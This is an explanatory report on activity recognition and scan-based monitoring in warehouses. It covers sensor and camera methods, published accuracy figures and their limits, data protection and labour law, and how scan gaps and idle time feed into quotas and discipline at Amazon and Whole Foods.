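# Activity recognition in warehouses: what monitoring of picking and handling means for labour rights and data protection

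## Warehouse tasks, monitoring tools and the basic rules

Activity recognition is software that infers from sensor or video data what a person is doing, such as walking, reaching or packing. Warehouses have long used barcode scanners to log each item a worker handles, and activity recognition extends this monitoring to the seconds between scans. Its developers offer it as a way to plan shifts, rearrange shelves and see how workers spend their time. The same data can also be used to score each worker, so labour law and data protection law are both relevant.

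### One order, from truck to parcel

Suppose a customer orders a blouse. Some weeks earlier, it arrived at the warehouse by truck. A worker at the receiving dock unloaded the carton, opened it, counted the contents, checked for damage and scanned the barcode, after which the stock system listed the blouse as present. A second worker did the stowing, which means putting incoming items into storage. She pushed a cart to the racks, found a free space, scanned the item and the location, and put the blouse there.

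When an order arrives, a worker picks it, which means taking the ordered items from their storage places. Batt and Gallino (2018), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, describe this step at a Californian warehouse that ships about 20,000 items of women's clothing a day. The picker pushes a cart carrying a laptop that shows a photograph of the next item and its bin number. A bin in this warehouse is a section of hanging rail. The picker chooses her own route to the bin, searches through about 47 garments, takes the right one off the rail, scans it and puts it in a box. Scanning the garment brings up the next item on the screen.

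Across 2.4 million picks, the average time was 49.2 seconds, or about 73 picks an hour. Each extra foot of walking added 0.21 seconds, and the average distance between picks was 86.5 feet, so walking accounts for roughly 18 of the 49 seconds. Crowded rails also slowed people down, with a pick taking 16% longer at the dense end of the usual range than at the sparse end.

At the packing table, another worker takes the items out of the box, checks them against the order, folds them, chooses a carton, tapes it shut, sticks on the label and scans the parcel out. Packing involves many hand movements and hardly any walking.

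### Why operators measure the work

The first reason is cost. Earlier research cited by Batt and Gallino puts picking at 55% to 65% of a warehouse's operating expenses, and most of that is labour. Their simulations suggest that a warehouse could raise productivity by about 5% by considering distance, crowded bins and the picker's experience when assigning and routing work. This gain would come from better planning and would not require pickers to work faster.

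An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance* (2024), also defended warehouse management systems as necessary for safety, quality and efficiency, and for tracking stock and parcels. The French data protection authority, CNIL, found more uses when it inspected the company. Its *Employee monitoring* (2024) reports that Amazon's French warehouses used scanner data to manage stock and orders in real time, decide whom to coach or move to another task, plan the work, appraise each employee every week and arrange training. The same scan provides the record of the item needed for stock control and the record of the person needed for appraisal, so switching off the scanners is rarely a realistic demand, and most disputes are about what the employer does with the records afterwards.

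Employers timed manual work long before they had software for it. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor split jobs into steps and timed them with a stopwatch, and Frank and Lillian Gilbreth split the steps further into elemental motions such as searching and selecting. In *Methods-time measurement*, Maynard, Stegemerten and Schwab (1948) described a system that needed no stopwatch, in which an analyst lists the motions a task requires and adds up a predetermined time for each. From the late 1970s, American consultants built such "engineered standards" for grocery warehouses, where a computer compared the time allowed for an order with the time the worker took. Most of the underlying motion times came from bench and assembly work and were poorly suited to heavy lifting. In *Physical Fatigue and Stresses in Warehouse Operations*, Garg, Hagglund and Mericle (1983) recorded oxygen uptake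 and heart rate in 69 workers at three American grocery warehouses and judged the standards physiologically unacceptable. In two of the three, a worker's performance index (allowed time divided by actual time, times 100) bore no significant relation to the energy the worker spent. Australian grocers nevertheless adopted engineered standards in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In *When algorithmic management was new*, O'Neill, Kelly and colleagues argue that this episode prepared the ground there for algorithmic management, meaning software that allocates, times and evaluates work. Today's warehouse management systems can use scanners to compare allowed and actual times continuously.

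### Three sources of data

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal policy for Congress, reviewed workplace monitoring in September 2025. Its *Digital Surveillance* lists scanners, cameras, wearable devices and productivity monitoring for warehouses. Productivity monitoring is more a use of data than a device, so the data come from the scanners, cameras and wearable devices.

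A scanner event is the time-stamped record made when a worker scans a barcode with a device logged in under their name. In Batt and Gallino's data, each event held little more than a time, an employee code, an item and a bin. An employer can use a series of these events to calculate items per hour and the length of every gap between scans. The events do not show the route the picker walked, how she lifted the item, or what happened in a gap. Some work leaves no scan. Amazon distinguishes direct tasks, such as stowing and picking, from indirect tasks, which its scanners do not fully capture. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal analysis of the French case, gives moving bins, checking for errors and training new colleagues as examples of indirect tasks. The records can also be wrong. Batt and Gallino had to discard two weeks of data, perhaps 220,000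 picks, because of a fault in the company's tracking system.

Worn inertial sensors fill part of the gap because they record whether or not the wearer scans anything. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, usually at the wrist, arm or torso. It records an arm's swing but not which item the hand is holding or why. It also does not give the wearer's position, so operators often add a location tag, a small radio transmitter whose signal strength at several receivers indicates roughly where the wearer is. Warehouses are poorly suited to this method because packages and human bodies block and reflect the signals, and radio conditions change whenever the stock does, as Kano, Mori and colleagues (2025) explain in *CorVS+*.

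Kano and colleagues point out that a smartphone can serve as both the picker's handheld terminal and a motion sensor, and that terminals running Android are already on the market. *GenHAR* (2026) reports on an activity recognition program installed on the handheld terminals that couriers carry at JD Logistics, a large Chinese delivery company. The program took up 183 kilobytes and needed less than a hundredth of a second, on average, to recognise an activity. JD's couriers deliver parcels rather than pick them, but they carry the same type of device as pickers. An employer who buys only scanners may therefore have bought motion sensors too, so a works council (the elected body that represents employees within a company) would do well to ask about the software as well as the hardware.

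Cameras record where people stand in relation to shelves, carts and goods, which the other two tools miss. In *Multi-Camera Worker Tracking in Logistics Warehouse Considering Wide-Angle Distortion*, Mori, Kano and colleagues (2025) followed workers across the receiving area of a Japanese warehouse, using 19 ceiling-mounted cameras out of more than 80 fixed cameras on five floors. Stacked goods hid parts of people's bodies, and the wide-angle lenses made the same person look different in different parts of the image. Overhead cameras also tend not to show who a person is, because faces are out of view and colleagues may wear the same uniform.

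That anonymity lasts only while the video is not combined with other data. CorVS+, the method of Kano and colleagues, is designed to compare each path on the video with the motion signals from the device each worker carries, and to attach an identity to the path where the two match. It has the least motion to compare when several people stand still, as workers do when they inspect items. Because the scanner supplies a name and an item, the sensor supplies movement and the camera supplies location, the combination deserves more attention than any single device when a system is assessed.

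### How activity recognition differs from counting scans

Reining, Moya Rueda and colleagues, in *Towards a Framework for Semi-Automated Annotation of Human Order Picking Activities*, describe activity recognition as a classification task. The software cuts sensor data into short segments and assigns each one to an activity from a list that people drew up beforehand. They separate three levels of description. A simple movement is, for instance, moving an arm or a foot. An activity is a combination of movements, such as reaching forward with empty hands or lifting a box. A process step is a sequence of activities that makes sense to the warehouse, such as reaching forward and then lifting a box to pick it up. Context can help the software identify the activity. *Applications of human activity recognition in industrial processes*, a 2022 article, gives the example of an employee who stands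 next to a shelf with a scanner in hand.

A scan count involves hardly any interpretation. It records that a worker scanned a barcode at a particular time, and someone can check a disputed figure by looking for the item. An activity label, by contrast, is an inference, and its error rate depends on the sensors, the people and the list of activities.

If a picker stops for four minutes to help a colleague right a tipped cart, the scanner data show a gap. Many systems would record it as idle time, which means only that the system registered no work, even if the person was working. Motion data from her wrist would show that she was busy, and the software might label part of the time as lifting, but an ordinary list of picking activities has no label for helping a colleague. GAO's interviewees raised the same problem with monitoring tools in general, which can make people look less productive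 for helping others. Activity recognition can thus correct one unfairness of the scan count, but a person still has to explain the reason for an activity.

### The parties and the legal terms

The employer chooses the system, sets the quota (the number of items a worker must complete in a given time) and acts on the results. The supplier built the software and usually knows far more than the employer about how it labels an activity. The worker carries the device and is often formally employed by another company. Wolters Kluwer reports that Amazon's French warehouses had 6,200 employees and 21,000 temporary workers in 2019. A union bargains for its members, often across many sites. A works council has legal rights to be informed about certain decisions or to agree to them.

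Two kinds of public authority may step in. A data protection authority examines what data the employer collects, how long it keeps them and who can see them, and it can impose fines. A labour inspectorate deals with safety, working hours and breaks, so it can address a quota that injures people even if the data handling is faultless. Courts can overrule either authority. In December 2023, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the country's highest administrative court cut the fine two years later and overturned key findings.

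In the European Union these disputes use the vocabulary of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since 2018.

- *Personal data* are information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified. A scan logged under an employee number qualifies, because the employer can look up whose number it is.
- The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. Here that is usually the employer, even when the data sit on the supplier's servers.
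- A *legal ground* is one of the justifications that Article 6 of the GDPR accepts for using personal data. Amazon relied on legitimate interest, which allows use without consent when the use is necessary and the person's rights do not outweigh it.
- *Data minimisation*, in Article 5, limits the data to what the purpose needs. CNIL applied it by asking whether a supervisor who wants to help a struggling picker needs every detail of the past month, and answered that live data and weekly summaries would do.

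### An invented warehouse for the calculations

The worked calculations use an invented warehouse with round figures, so that the sums are easy to check. It has 100 pickers on a shift. Each works 7.5 hours, or 27,000 seconds, with a handheld scanner, an inertial sensor on each wrist and cameras on the ceiling. Each picker's quota is 100 items an hour, or one every 36 seconds. That comes to 750 items per picker per shift, or 75,000 for the whole group.

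A quota of 100 items an hour is demanding by the standard of the Californian clothing warehouse. At 49.2 seconds a pick, someone working the full 27,000 seconds (7.5 hours) would pick about 549 items, some 200 short of the quota. But 100 an hour might be quite ordinary in a building with shorter walks and tidier shelves, so the number alone is not enough to judge whether the quota is fair.

The three sources produce very different amounts of data. A picker who meets the quota generates 750 item scans in a shift. If the software combines both wrists and assigns one label to each second, it produces 27,000 labels for the same picker, or 36 for every scan, and 2.7 million for the group. A ceiling camera that records five frames a second, the rate Mori and colleagues used, adds 135,000 images per shift. In the four minutes she spent on a colleague's tipped cart, the helper would have had to pick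 nearly seven items to keep up with her quota.

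## Finding out what the system recognises and how accurately

The software in the invented warehouse assigns each picker 27,000 activity labels per shift. Anyone assessing the system needs to know how it chooses these labels and how often they are wrong. In published laboratory tests, such software had overall F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of roughly 0.64 to 0.83 on workers whose data it had not been trained on. Scores for brief actions such as scanning were far lower.

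### From raw signals to labels

An inertial sensor measures acceleration along three axes and rotation around three, which gives six channels. At 100 readings a second, a picker's two wrist sensors produce 2 × 6 × 100 × 27,000 = 32.4 million values in a 7.5-hour shift (27,000 seconds). A single value means very little, because the same jerk of the wrist could be part of reaching, waving or scratching an itch.

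Cai, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 229 papers in *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition*. They describe the usual method, in which developers clean the signals, cut them into short pieces and train a model to label each piece. Niemann, Moya Rueda and colleagues (2026) used this method in a replica warehouse at a Fraunhofer logistics institute in Dortmund, and their paper, *DaRA Dataset*, gives enough detail for readers to follow each step.

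The first step is to synchronise the recordings, because sensors, cameras and scanners each run on their own clock. The participants in Dortmund began and ended every session with up to three distinctive movements, such as a jump or bringing their outstretched arms together above their heads. A jump leaves a sharp peak in the sensor data and is easy to find on video, so the researchers could line up the two recordings. A working site needs some equivalent, because if the scanner's clock runs two seconds ahead of the wrist sensor's, the software will match each scan with the wrong movement.

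Next, the software cuts the signals into time windows. In Dortmund each window lasted 1.5 seconds and a new one began every quarter of a second, so neighbouring windows overlapped heavily. Participants wore a sensor on each wrist and one on the belt, which together produced 18 channels and 2,700 numbers per window. The window length is a compromise, because a very short window may capture only half a reach, while a long one may contain a reach and two steps but still receive a single label.

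A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then turns the 2,700 numbers into a label. Its first layers slide small filters along the time axis, and each filter responds to a short pattern, such as the jolt of a footstep. Later layers combine these patterns into a score for every activity on the list, and the activity with the highest score becomes the label. Training compares the network's label with the one a person gave and adjusts the filters slightly, many thousands of times.

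*LARa*, a 2020 study from the same Dortmund group, tested a less direct method. The network first predicted whether each of 19 features was present in the movement, such as taking a step, using the right hand or holding something bulky. The software then looked up the activity that best matched those features. This raised the share of correct labels from 69% to 75%. The method may also help in a dispute, because people can check "right hand in use" against a video more easily than an activity label.

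At this stage, the system may still label ten seconds of continuous walking as walking, walking, handling, walking. Smoothing replaces the stray label with that of its neighbours and joins identical consecutive labels into one activity with a start and an end, but it can also remove short activities. In the *LARa* recordings, people stood still for 1.7 seconds at a time on average and handled things at shoulder height or above for 2.7 seconds, so a filter that deletes every activity shorter than three seconds would remove much of both.

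### From a movement to a task step

After smoothing, the software produces a line such as "reach, two seconds". A warehouse manager wants "pick item 3 of order 12", which the wrist data cannot supply without the worker's location and data from the order system.

To track location, the Dortmund researchers placed 54 Bluetooth transmitters around the laboratory and one on each of three carts. The worn devices measured the strength of each signal ten times a second. The metal racks made aisles easier to tell apart because they blocked radio signals, so a transmitter in one aisle was hard to receive in the next. Open areas such as the packing zone were harder to tell apart. To track orders, a warehouse management system logged each pick that a participant confirmed on a handheld terminal.

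In the invented warehouse, the wrist sensors might show a reach at 10:14:07. The location tag puts the picker in aisle 3, and the next open line of her order is a blouse in aisle 3. Nine seconds later, the scanner records that blouse. The software can then log the reach as part of picking item 3 of order 12. If she had reached into the same shelf a moment earlier to push back a box that was sticking out, the software would probably have counted that as part of the pick too.

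Niemann and colleagues labelled both movements and task steps in their recordings, but they left automatic recognition of the steps to future work, so their accuracy figures cover only movements. A supplier that advertises recognition of task steps should therefore have separate accuracy figures for them.

*Context-Aware Human Activity Recognition in Industrial Processes* (2021), another study from the group, tested whether this kind of context helps. It introduced a dataset called CAARL, with 140 minutes of picking and packing by two people. They wore suits with reflective markers, and 12 objects, including carts, racks and a packing table, carried markers too. The software reached an F1 score of 0.716 using body movements alone, and 0.820 when the positions of the objects were added. The most useful objects were the packing table and the cart handle, whose movement is good evidence that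 somebody is moving the cart.

CAARL gives good reason to expect that context helps, but the size of that gain is doubtful. The same paper gives separate scores for six activities, and these average 0.70 without context and 0.71 with it. Even a perfect score on a seventh activity would raise the average with context only to 0.75. The two participants also appeared in both the training data and the test data.

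### Where the right answers come from

A network learns from labels that people assign while watching recordings, and testers count its errors by comparing its output with labels of the same kind. Labelling is slow. For DaRA, 15 annotators spent 1,572 hours labelling 32 hours of video, and eight reviewers spent another 361 hours. The labels covered 12 categories, from leg movements to the position of the cart. Labelling the main activity alone took 5.4 minutes per minute of video, and at that pace one picker's shift in the invented warehouse would take about 40 hours to label. For *LARa*, 758 minutes of recordings took 474 hours to label and 143 hours to revise. For *OpenPack* (Yoshimura, Morales and colleagues, 2024), three annotators took about a year to label 53.8 hours of packing.

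The datasets are small because of this cost, which also gives suppliers a strong reason to reuse a model from elsewhere instead of labelling recordings from the customer's own building.

The annotators did not always agree. *DaRA Dataset* measures their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 100% for perfect agreement and 0% for the agreement expected by chance. On short test excerpts, kappa for the main activity was 76% at first and 81% after review. For torso movements it rose from 41% to 82%, partly because reviewers replaced "unknown" with a definite label. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on which order the person was working on.

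Trained annotators with several camera views still disagreed noticeably about what to call a movement or when it began. Some apparent software errors may be cases on which two annotators would have disagreed. If a picker contests a label, having one person review the video may not settle the matter.

### Reading an F1 score

The F1 score combines precision, the share of the software's labels that are right, and recall, the share of the actual activity that the software labels correctly. Suppose a picker in the invented warehouse spends 750 seconds of her shift scanning, one second for each item. The software labels 600 seconds as scanning, and 450 of those labels are right. Precision is then 75% (450 of 600) and recall is 60% (450 of 750). The F1 score, their harmonic mean, is about 67%.

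- Precision is the share of the labels that are right: 450 ÷ 600 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the true cases that the software found: 450 ÷ 750 = 0.60.
- F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

The F1 score stays close to the lower of precision and recall. When DaRA participants confirmed a pick by ticking a paper list with a pen, the network's label was right 91% of the time it appeared (precision), but it appeared in only 3% of the cases where it should have (recall). The F1 score is 0.06, while a plain average would be 0.47.

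A sales brochure is likely to give one F1 score for all activities together, and the method of averaging can change it greatly. A weighted average counts each activity in proportion to how often it occurs, while a macro average counts them all equally. DaRA's basic network has a weighted F1 of 0.70 but a macro F1 of 0.48, because scanning and three ways of confirming a pick all score 0.11 or less. Handling things at waist height makes up 45% of the test data, so a program that gave every window that label would be right 45% of the time.

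| Dataset | People and length | Sensors behind the result | Activities | Tested on | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LARa*, 2020 | 14 people, 12.6 hours | Reflective markers, infrared cameras | 7 | 3 unseen people | 0.64 to 0.74 (weighted) |
| CAARL, 2021 | 2 people, 2.3 hours | Reflective markers on people and objects | 6 | The same 2 people | 0.72, or 0.82 with context (macro) |
| OpenPack, 2024 | 16 people, 53.8 hours | One wrist sensor | 10 | Each person in turn, unseen | 0.83 in the simplest scenario (macro) |
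| DaRA, 2026 | 18 people, 31.9 hours | Sensors on wrists and belt | 11 | 3 unseen people | 0.70 to 0.74 (weighted) |

These scores cannot be ranked against each other because they come from different settings and tasks. *LARa* and CAARL relied on a motion capture studio that no warehouse would install. OpenPack has the best score, but it covers only packing at a single workbench. Its ten activities are whole operations, such as assembling a box, and they follow a fairly fixed order, which the most successful model used to identify them. A different model and test can give a much lower result on the same data. In *SOS*, Ha, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained a network partly on artificial sensor data for a 2025 competition based on OpenPack. Their best macro F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.61 without the artificial data.

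### Testing on workers the software has no data on

People differ in height, strength, handedness and habit. A network trained on a worker's data may have learned how that worker moves, so testing it on the same worker can overstate its accuracy for others. Cai and colleagues write that tests on the same people usually give high accuracy and do not reflect real use. They list other changes that can reduce accuracy, including new devices, sensor positions and activities, and cite earlier research in which accuracy fell by as much as 42.4% under such changes.

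This matters in practice because staff turnover constantly brings new people into warehouses, and nobody will label hours of video for each of them. Amazon's French warehouses, for instance, had more than three times as many temporary workers as employees in 2019.

Yoshimura and colleagues tested their model properly, training it on every participant but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each participant. They also trained a model on a single session by the worker it would be tested on. Labelling that session of 20 boxes took about five hours, and the F1 score in the simplest scenario was only 0.67, compared with 0.83 for the model trained on many other people. When the work was regular, adding people to the training data improved results quickly up to about four people. When the work was irregular or rushed, each additional person brought a small further gain.

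It also matters who the unseen people are. DaRA's participants were between 21 and 67 years old, but the three in the test were 21, 25 and 32. All three were right-handed and none had order-picking experience. Participants aged 50 or over took up to about 35% longer than the youngest, so age affected how people worked. The published score does not measure how well the network would recognise the movements of a 60-year-old picker.

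### Which activities the software confuses

The most useful document in any accuracy report is the confusion matrix, a table that sets what people were really doing against the label the software gave. DaRA's matrix shows where the overall figure of 72% correct labels comes from. (The paper's separate list of precision and recall appears to have its two headings swapped, but this does not affect F1.)

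The network did well on pushing a cart, with an F1 score of 0.82, and on walking and waist-height handling, with 0.78 each. But it recognised only 7% of the scanning windows and labelled about half of them as waist-height handling, which involves similar arm movements. For confirming a pick, whether with a pen, a screen or a button, it recognised only 3%. Niemann and colleagues point out that these actions are brief, that the data contain few examples of them, and that not every participant performed them. More than half of the network's errors were other activities mislabelled as waist-height handling.

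The poor result for scanning matters less because the scanner already records each scan. For this reason, Yoshimura and colleagues recommend combining motion data with scanner logs. Errors matter more for activities that nothing else records, the most important of which is standing.

Results for standing vary widely. With its direct method, the *LARa* network recognised 3% of the standing windows and labelled three quarters as waist-height handling. The yes-or-no questions raised the share recognised to 24%. In the CAARL study, the F1 score for standing was 0.21 without context and 0.15 with all of it, and the paper describes standing as a leftover category for behaviour that fits nowhere else. In DaRA the score was 0.74. Someone who stands still at a rack may be reading the display or searching for the right item, as pickers in the Californian warehouse had to. A correct "standing" label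 therefore does not prove that a worker was idle, which matters once the labels feed into a performance score.

If DaRA's error rate applied to the invented warehouse, about 7,500 of a picker's 27,000 labels per shift would be wrong, covering roughly two hours and five minutes of work.

Totals can be much more accurate than single labels, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The DaRA network missed a quarter of the true walking windows, but it also mistook other activities for walking, so its total for walking was only 6% too low. Its totals were 17% too high for waist-height handling, 17% too low for standing and 61% too low for scanning. These figures pool three people, and the totals for one person could be further off. The same software might be accurate enough to estimate how much walking a shelf layout causes, but not to establish what a particular picker was doing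 at a given moment.

### From the laboratory to a working site

All four datasets come from replicas of workplaces. *DaRA Dataset* surveys datasets relevant to industry since 2008 and counts only four from real environments. Two of these cover everyday activities and sport. The most recent, the MPP dataset of 2025, covers four people and less than three and a half hours of industrial work.

Several differences between a laboratory and a warehouse probably make the published scores too optimistic. None of DaRA's participants were professional warehouse workers, and all of them had qualifications for university entrance. The longest DaRA recording also lasted only two hours and 35 minutes, about a third of a shift. Even in that time, the participant who had been fastest in the first three tasks became the slowest of the four people who did the final two. The researchers attribute this to fatigue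 after a quick start and long waits.

Working pace may also affect accuracy. In one OpenPack scenario, the researchers used an alarm to hurry the participants, and recognition scores were lower than in any other scenario. A warehouse's labels could therefore be least reliable during seasonal peaks, when workers may be rushed.

The published error rates do not cover activities outside the list a network is trained to recognise. *LARa* excludes by design anything irrelevant to warehousing, such as smoking or making coffee. DaRA has a label for "another main activity", but the researchers did not train the network on it, and it does not appear in the confusion matrix. In a real building, people do unlisted things all day, such as helping with a tipped cart, and a network without an "unknown" label has to assign them one of its existing labels.

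According to Niemann and colleagues, MotionMiners and ProGlove already sell products that recognise activities in logistics. MotionMiners made the sensors for DaRA and employed two of the paper's eight authors. Their paper gives no accuracy figures from customers' sites. The program on JD Logistics couriers' handheld terminals is reportedly in use, but couriers move differently from pickers, so this deployment cannot replace a test in a warehouse.

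Systems may be more accurate than the published scores suggest. Niemann and colleagues call their results preliminary and suggest trying other types of model. Cai and colleagues describe current work on large language models and on training with unlabelled data, both of which aim to make recognition less dependent on the people and places in the training set. A supplier with a newer model, including one that interprets video directly, may do considerably better than DaRA's network. A test in the building where the system will run would show whether it does.

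Such a test is affordable. Filming ten pickers for half an hour each gives 300 minutes of video, and at the pace of DaRA's annotation, one person could label the main activities in 27 hours. Having a second person label the same video would double the work and show how far the two agree. The pickers should differ in age, build and experience, and some of the filming should be done at a busy time. Filming workers for a test also uses their personal data, so the employer has to establish a legal basis and consult the works council beforehand.

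### Questions for the supplier

- Which labels does the system use, and how does the supplier define each one? What happens when a worker does something that is not on the list?
- Whom did the supplier test it on? The answer should give the number of people, their ages, their handedness and their experience, and state whether any of them were also in the training data.
- Where did the test take place, how long did each person work, and at what pace? Were the sensors the same model, in the same position on the body, as the ones on offer?
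- What are the precision and recall for each activity? Can the supplier hand over the full confusion matrix?
- Is the overall F1 score a weighted or a macro average?
- If the system reports task steps such as "pick item 3 of order 12", how often are those right, as distinct from the movements underneath?
- What is the shortest activity that survives the smoothing?
- How closely did the human annotators agree, and will the supplier accept a test on site before the contract becomes binding?

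## Tracing how recognised tasks become performance scores

A scan or an activity label affects a picker's job once the employer turns it into a number and compares it with a quota or with her colleagues' results. In the best-documented systems, nearly all of these numbers come from scanners and workstation log-ins, and a few come from cameras. None of the disciplinary cases described below involved worn motion sensors. Idle time is the weakest measure because employers infer it from an absence of data.

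### From a scan to a warning

Suppose a picker in the invented warehouse finds a collapsed pallet across her aisle and spends 30 minutes clearing it, during which she scans nothing. For the other seven hours of her shift she works exactly at the quota of one item every 36 seconds, and she finishes with 700 items.

The software calculates the time per item by subtracting the time of each scan from the time of the next. It adds up each picker's results for the shift and compares them with the quota or with other pickers' results. If a picker's performance falls below a cut-off, her name appears on a supervisor's list. The supervisor asks her about the gap and either accepts her explanation or passes the case to the personnel department, which can issue a warning. Several warnings within a set period can lead to dismissal.

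A supervisor who accepts the explanation may record the half hour as indirect work, which removes it from the calculation and changes all four of the usual measures.

| Measure | Formula | Half hour counted | Half hour entered as indirect work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per hour | Items ÷ hours | 700 ÷ 7.5 = 93.3 | 700 ÷ 7 = 100 |
| Average time per item | Seconds ÷ items | 27,000 ÷ 700 = 38.6 seconds | 25,200 ÷ 700 = 36 seconds |
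| Share of expected time | Items × 36 seconds ÷ actual seconds | 25,200 ÷ 27,000 = 93% | 25,200 ÷ 25,200 = 100% |
| Idle time | Sum of all gaps above a set length | 30 minutes | 0 minutes |

The share of expected time is the same ratio as the performance index that American grocery warehouses used in the 1980s. Employers may also rank workers by any of these figures. A picker's rank depends on everyone else's results, so it can drop even when her own work has not changed.

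Labels from a wrist sensor would correct only the last row, reducing her idle time. She would still have 700 items instead of 750.

### Rates at Amazon

The most detailed public evidence concerns Amazon, which tracks many of its warehouse workers through scanners, badge swipes and workstation software, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Much of this evidence comes from a December 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). Amazon said the report was factually wrong and objected that the staff had spoken to only 135 people from a US workforce of more than 800,000. The report is openly hostile to the company, so its most dependable parts are the internal documents and lawyers' letters that Amazon supplied.

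Workers in warehouses where robots bring the shelves to them told the committee's staff that they were expected to pick between 350 and 450 items an hour, or stow between 220 and 350. At 450 an hour, a picker has eight seconds per item. Amazon also measures the average time between scans, which it calls takt time, a term from manufacturing. One worker had to keep his average at 13 seconds or less across the whole shift, including toilet visits and machine faults. If he left his station for ten minutes, he would have to average 10.8 seconds an item for the next 50 minutes to bring the hour's average back to 13.

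Amazon denies that these are quotas in the usual sense. It appealed after California fined it in 2024 for failing to give workers written notice of quotas. In a statement carried by Fortune (2024), the company said it had no "fixed quotas" and judged individuals over a long period in relation to the whole site's performance. However, a worker's photograph of a warehouse whiteboard shows expected rates of 250 and 600 packages an hour for different packing jobs, and the committee's staff saw a similar board on a tour in Maryland. Both accounts can be true if the rates change with the season and the team's pace. In that case, a worker still has to meet a target, but it is harder for her to know it in advance.

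Amazon's lawyers told the committee that each week the company compares a worker's speed with that of others doing the same job in the same building, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline. They said that new workers are exempt for their first 160 hours and that very few people lose their jobs this way. Under a 2020 internal policy, workers could be disciplined only if they were also at or below half the expected rate, but the committee could not establish whether that condition still applies.

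Older records show discipline for much smaller shortfalls. Reuters examined files from a case before the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organise. In October 2017, Amazon warned a New Jersey worker of possible dismissal for scanning 164 items an hour, 94% of the target of about 175. In the year to April 2020, managers at its Staten Island warehouse in New York issued more than 13,000 "disciplines", a term that covers warnings, suspensions and dismissals. That is roughly two and a half for each of the site's approximately 5,300 employees, although turnover probably spread them over more people. Amazon told Reuters that the write-ups in the files did not accurately reflect its current policies, and that most of its critical feedback concerned attendance.

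### Time off task

In addition to the rate at which workers scan items, Amazon measures the gaps between scans as "time off task". Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"* summarises filings with the labour board, which show that the company tracked this time with handheld scanners and included toilet visits, conversations with colleagues and wrong turns in the building.

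Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023) set out the procedure for managers on Staten Island. The date is the year in which Foxglove, a British campaign group, published the document, and the rules in it use a definition that Amazon has since replaced. The software ignored gaps shorter than five minutes and added up the rest. During each shift, every manager looked up the person with the highest total, the "top offender", and held what the company calls a "seek to understand" conversation. If the manager accepted a reason, such as a fault in the tracking, those minutes came off the total. The remainder determined the penalty:

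- 30 to 59 minutes led to a first written warning.
- 60 to 119 minutes in a day led to a final warning, as did 30 to 59 minutes for someone who already had a first warning from the past 12 months.
- Two hours or more in a day led to dismissal, as did 30 minutes for someone on a final warning.

The personnel department had to approve each warning. Employees with at least 90 days' service could appeal, but agency workers could not.

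Because of the five-minute limit, six gaps of five minutes were enough for a written warning, but 30 gaps of four minutes, two hours in all, were not counted. The picker who cleared the aisle would have reached exactly 30 minutes, and her record would have depended on whether her manager accepted the reason.

In June 2021 Dave Clark, then head of Amazon's consumer business, announced that the company would average time off task over a longer period, but did not specify how long. He wrote that the metric was meant primarily to find problems with tools and secondarily to identify under-performing employees. His examples of legitimate reasons for logging off included talking to a manager and mechanical failure.

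By 2024, Amazon's lawyers were describing two measures to the Senate HELP Committee. "Unknown idle time" covers periods when a worker is logged on but inactive, or logged off without a valid reason for a total of at least 30 minutes. "Time off task" now starts only after more than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift. These definitions are more lenient than the five-minute rule, and they depend on log-ins as well as scans.

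Managers still continued to issue warnings for less than an hour of idle time. On 22 December 2023, a worker accumulated 48 minutes of unknown idle time between 7:30 and 12:10 and explained that he had needed the toilet several times. His manager exempted 14 minutes for walking there and back and gave him a first written warning for the other 34. The averaging announced in 2021 does not seem to have protected him, since all of that time came from a single morning.

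The names of these measures also change. A glossary by United for Respect, a campaign group for retail and warehouse workers, lists "idle time" and "Time Logged Incident" as newer terms at some sites. A works council should therefore ask for the formula behind a measure, whatever the supplier or employer calls it.

Close measurement of workers' speed is common in the warehouse industry. In the survey for Oxfam America's *At Work and Under Watch*, 72% of Amazon's warehouse workers and 67% of Walmart's reported that technology measured their speed in detail always or most of the time. In a separate survey of the whole industry, 58% of workers reported the same.

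### Picking groceries at Whole Foods

Amazon bought the grocery chain Whole Foods in 2017, and some of the chain's store workers now pick online orders from the shelves. Glaberson, Tucker and Solki (2026) gathered workers' accounts through an online survey and video interviews between 2024 and 2026. The Privacy Center at Georgetown Law published their study, *Whole Worker Surveillance*, in September 2026.

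Workers reported that the company tracks order pickers by units per hour, praises the fastest and disciplines the slowest. Cashiers are tracked by items scanned per hour, using data from the checkout software. Staff also described the REX tool, which managers had presented as a way to digitise food production and improve food safety. It now comes with a weekly scan target. One worker ended up on a list for being 75 scans short of a new target that nobody had mentioned.

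All of these scores are based on scans and checkout records. Workers also spoke of cameras everywhere, but they did not describe software that recognises their movements. One said that a worker who spends time helping customers could get into trouble for missing a quota, because no system counts the customers helped.

The survey suggests a further problem with correcting such figures. Among 31 workers who believed that Whole Foods monitored their conversations in person, 42% said this discouraged or stopped them from raising health and safety issues with colleagues, and 68% said the same of general complaints about work. Because the group is small and includes only workers who believed they were monitored, these percentages cannot be generalised to the chain's whole workforce. The study is an illustrated work of advocacy and includes no reply from the company. It provides useful testimony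 about how the measures work in practice, but it cannot show how often managers discipline people over them.

### Where cameras come in

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The eyes of Amazon* (2022) describes a video recognition system, known internally as Nike, that Amazon was introducing at its warehouse in Bolton, England, in 2020. Three cameras at each stowing station register where the worker puts an item, which largely replaces the handheld scanner. Amazon puts the system's accuracy at 95% and sends the remaining cases to reviewers in India and Costa Rica. If that rate applied evenly, a worker stowing 300 items an hour would have about 15 clips reviewed in that time.

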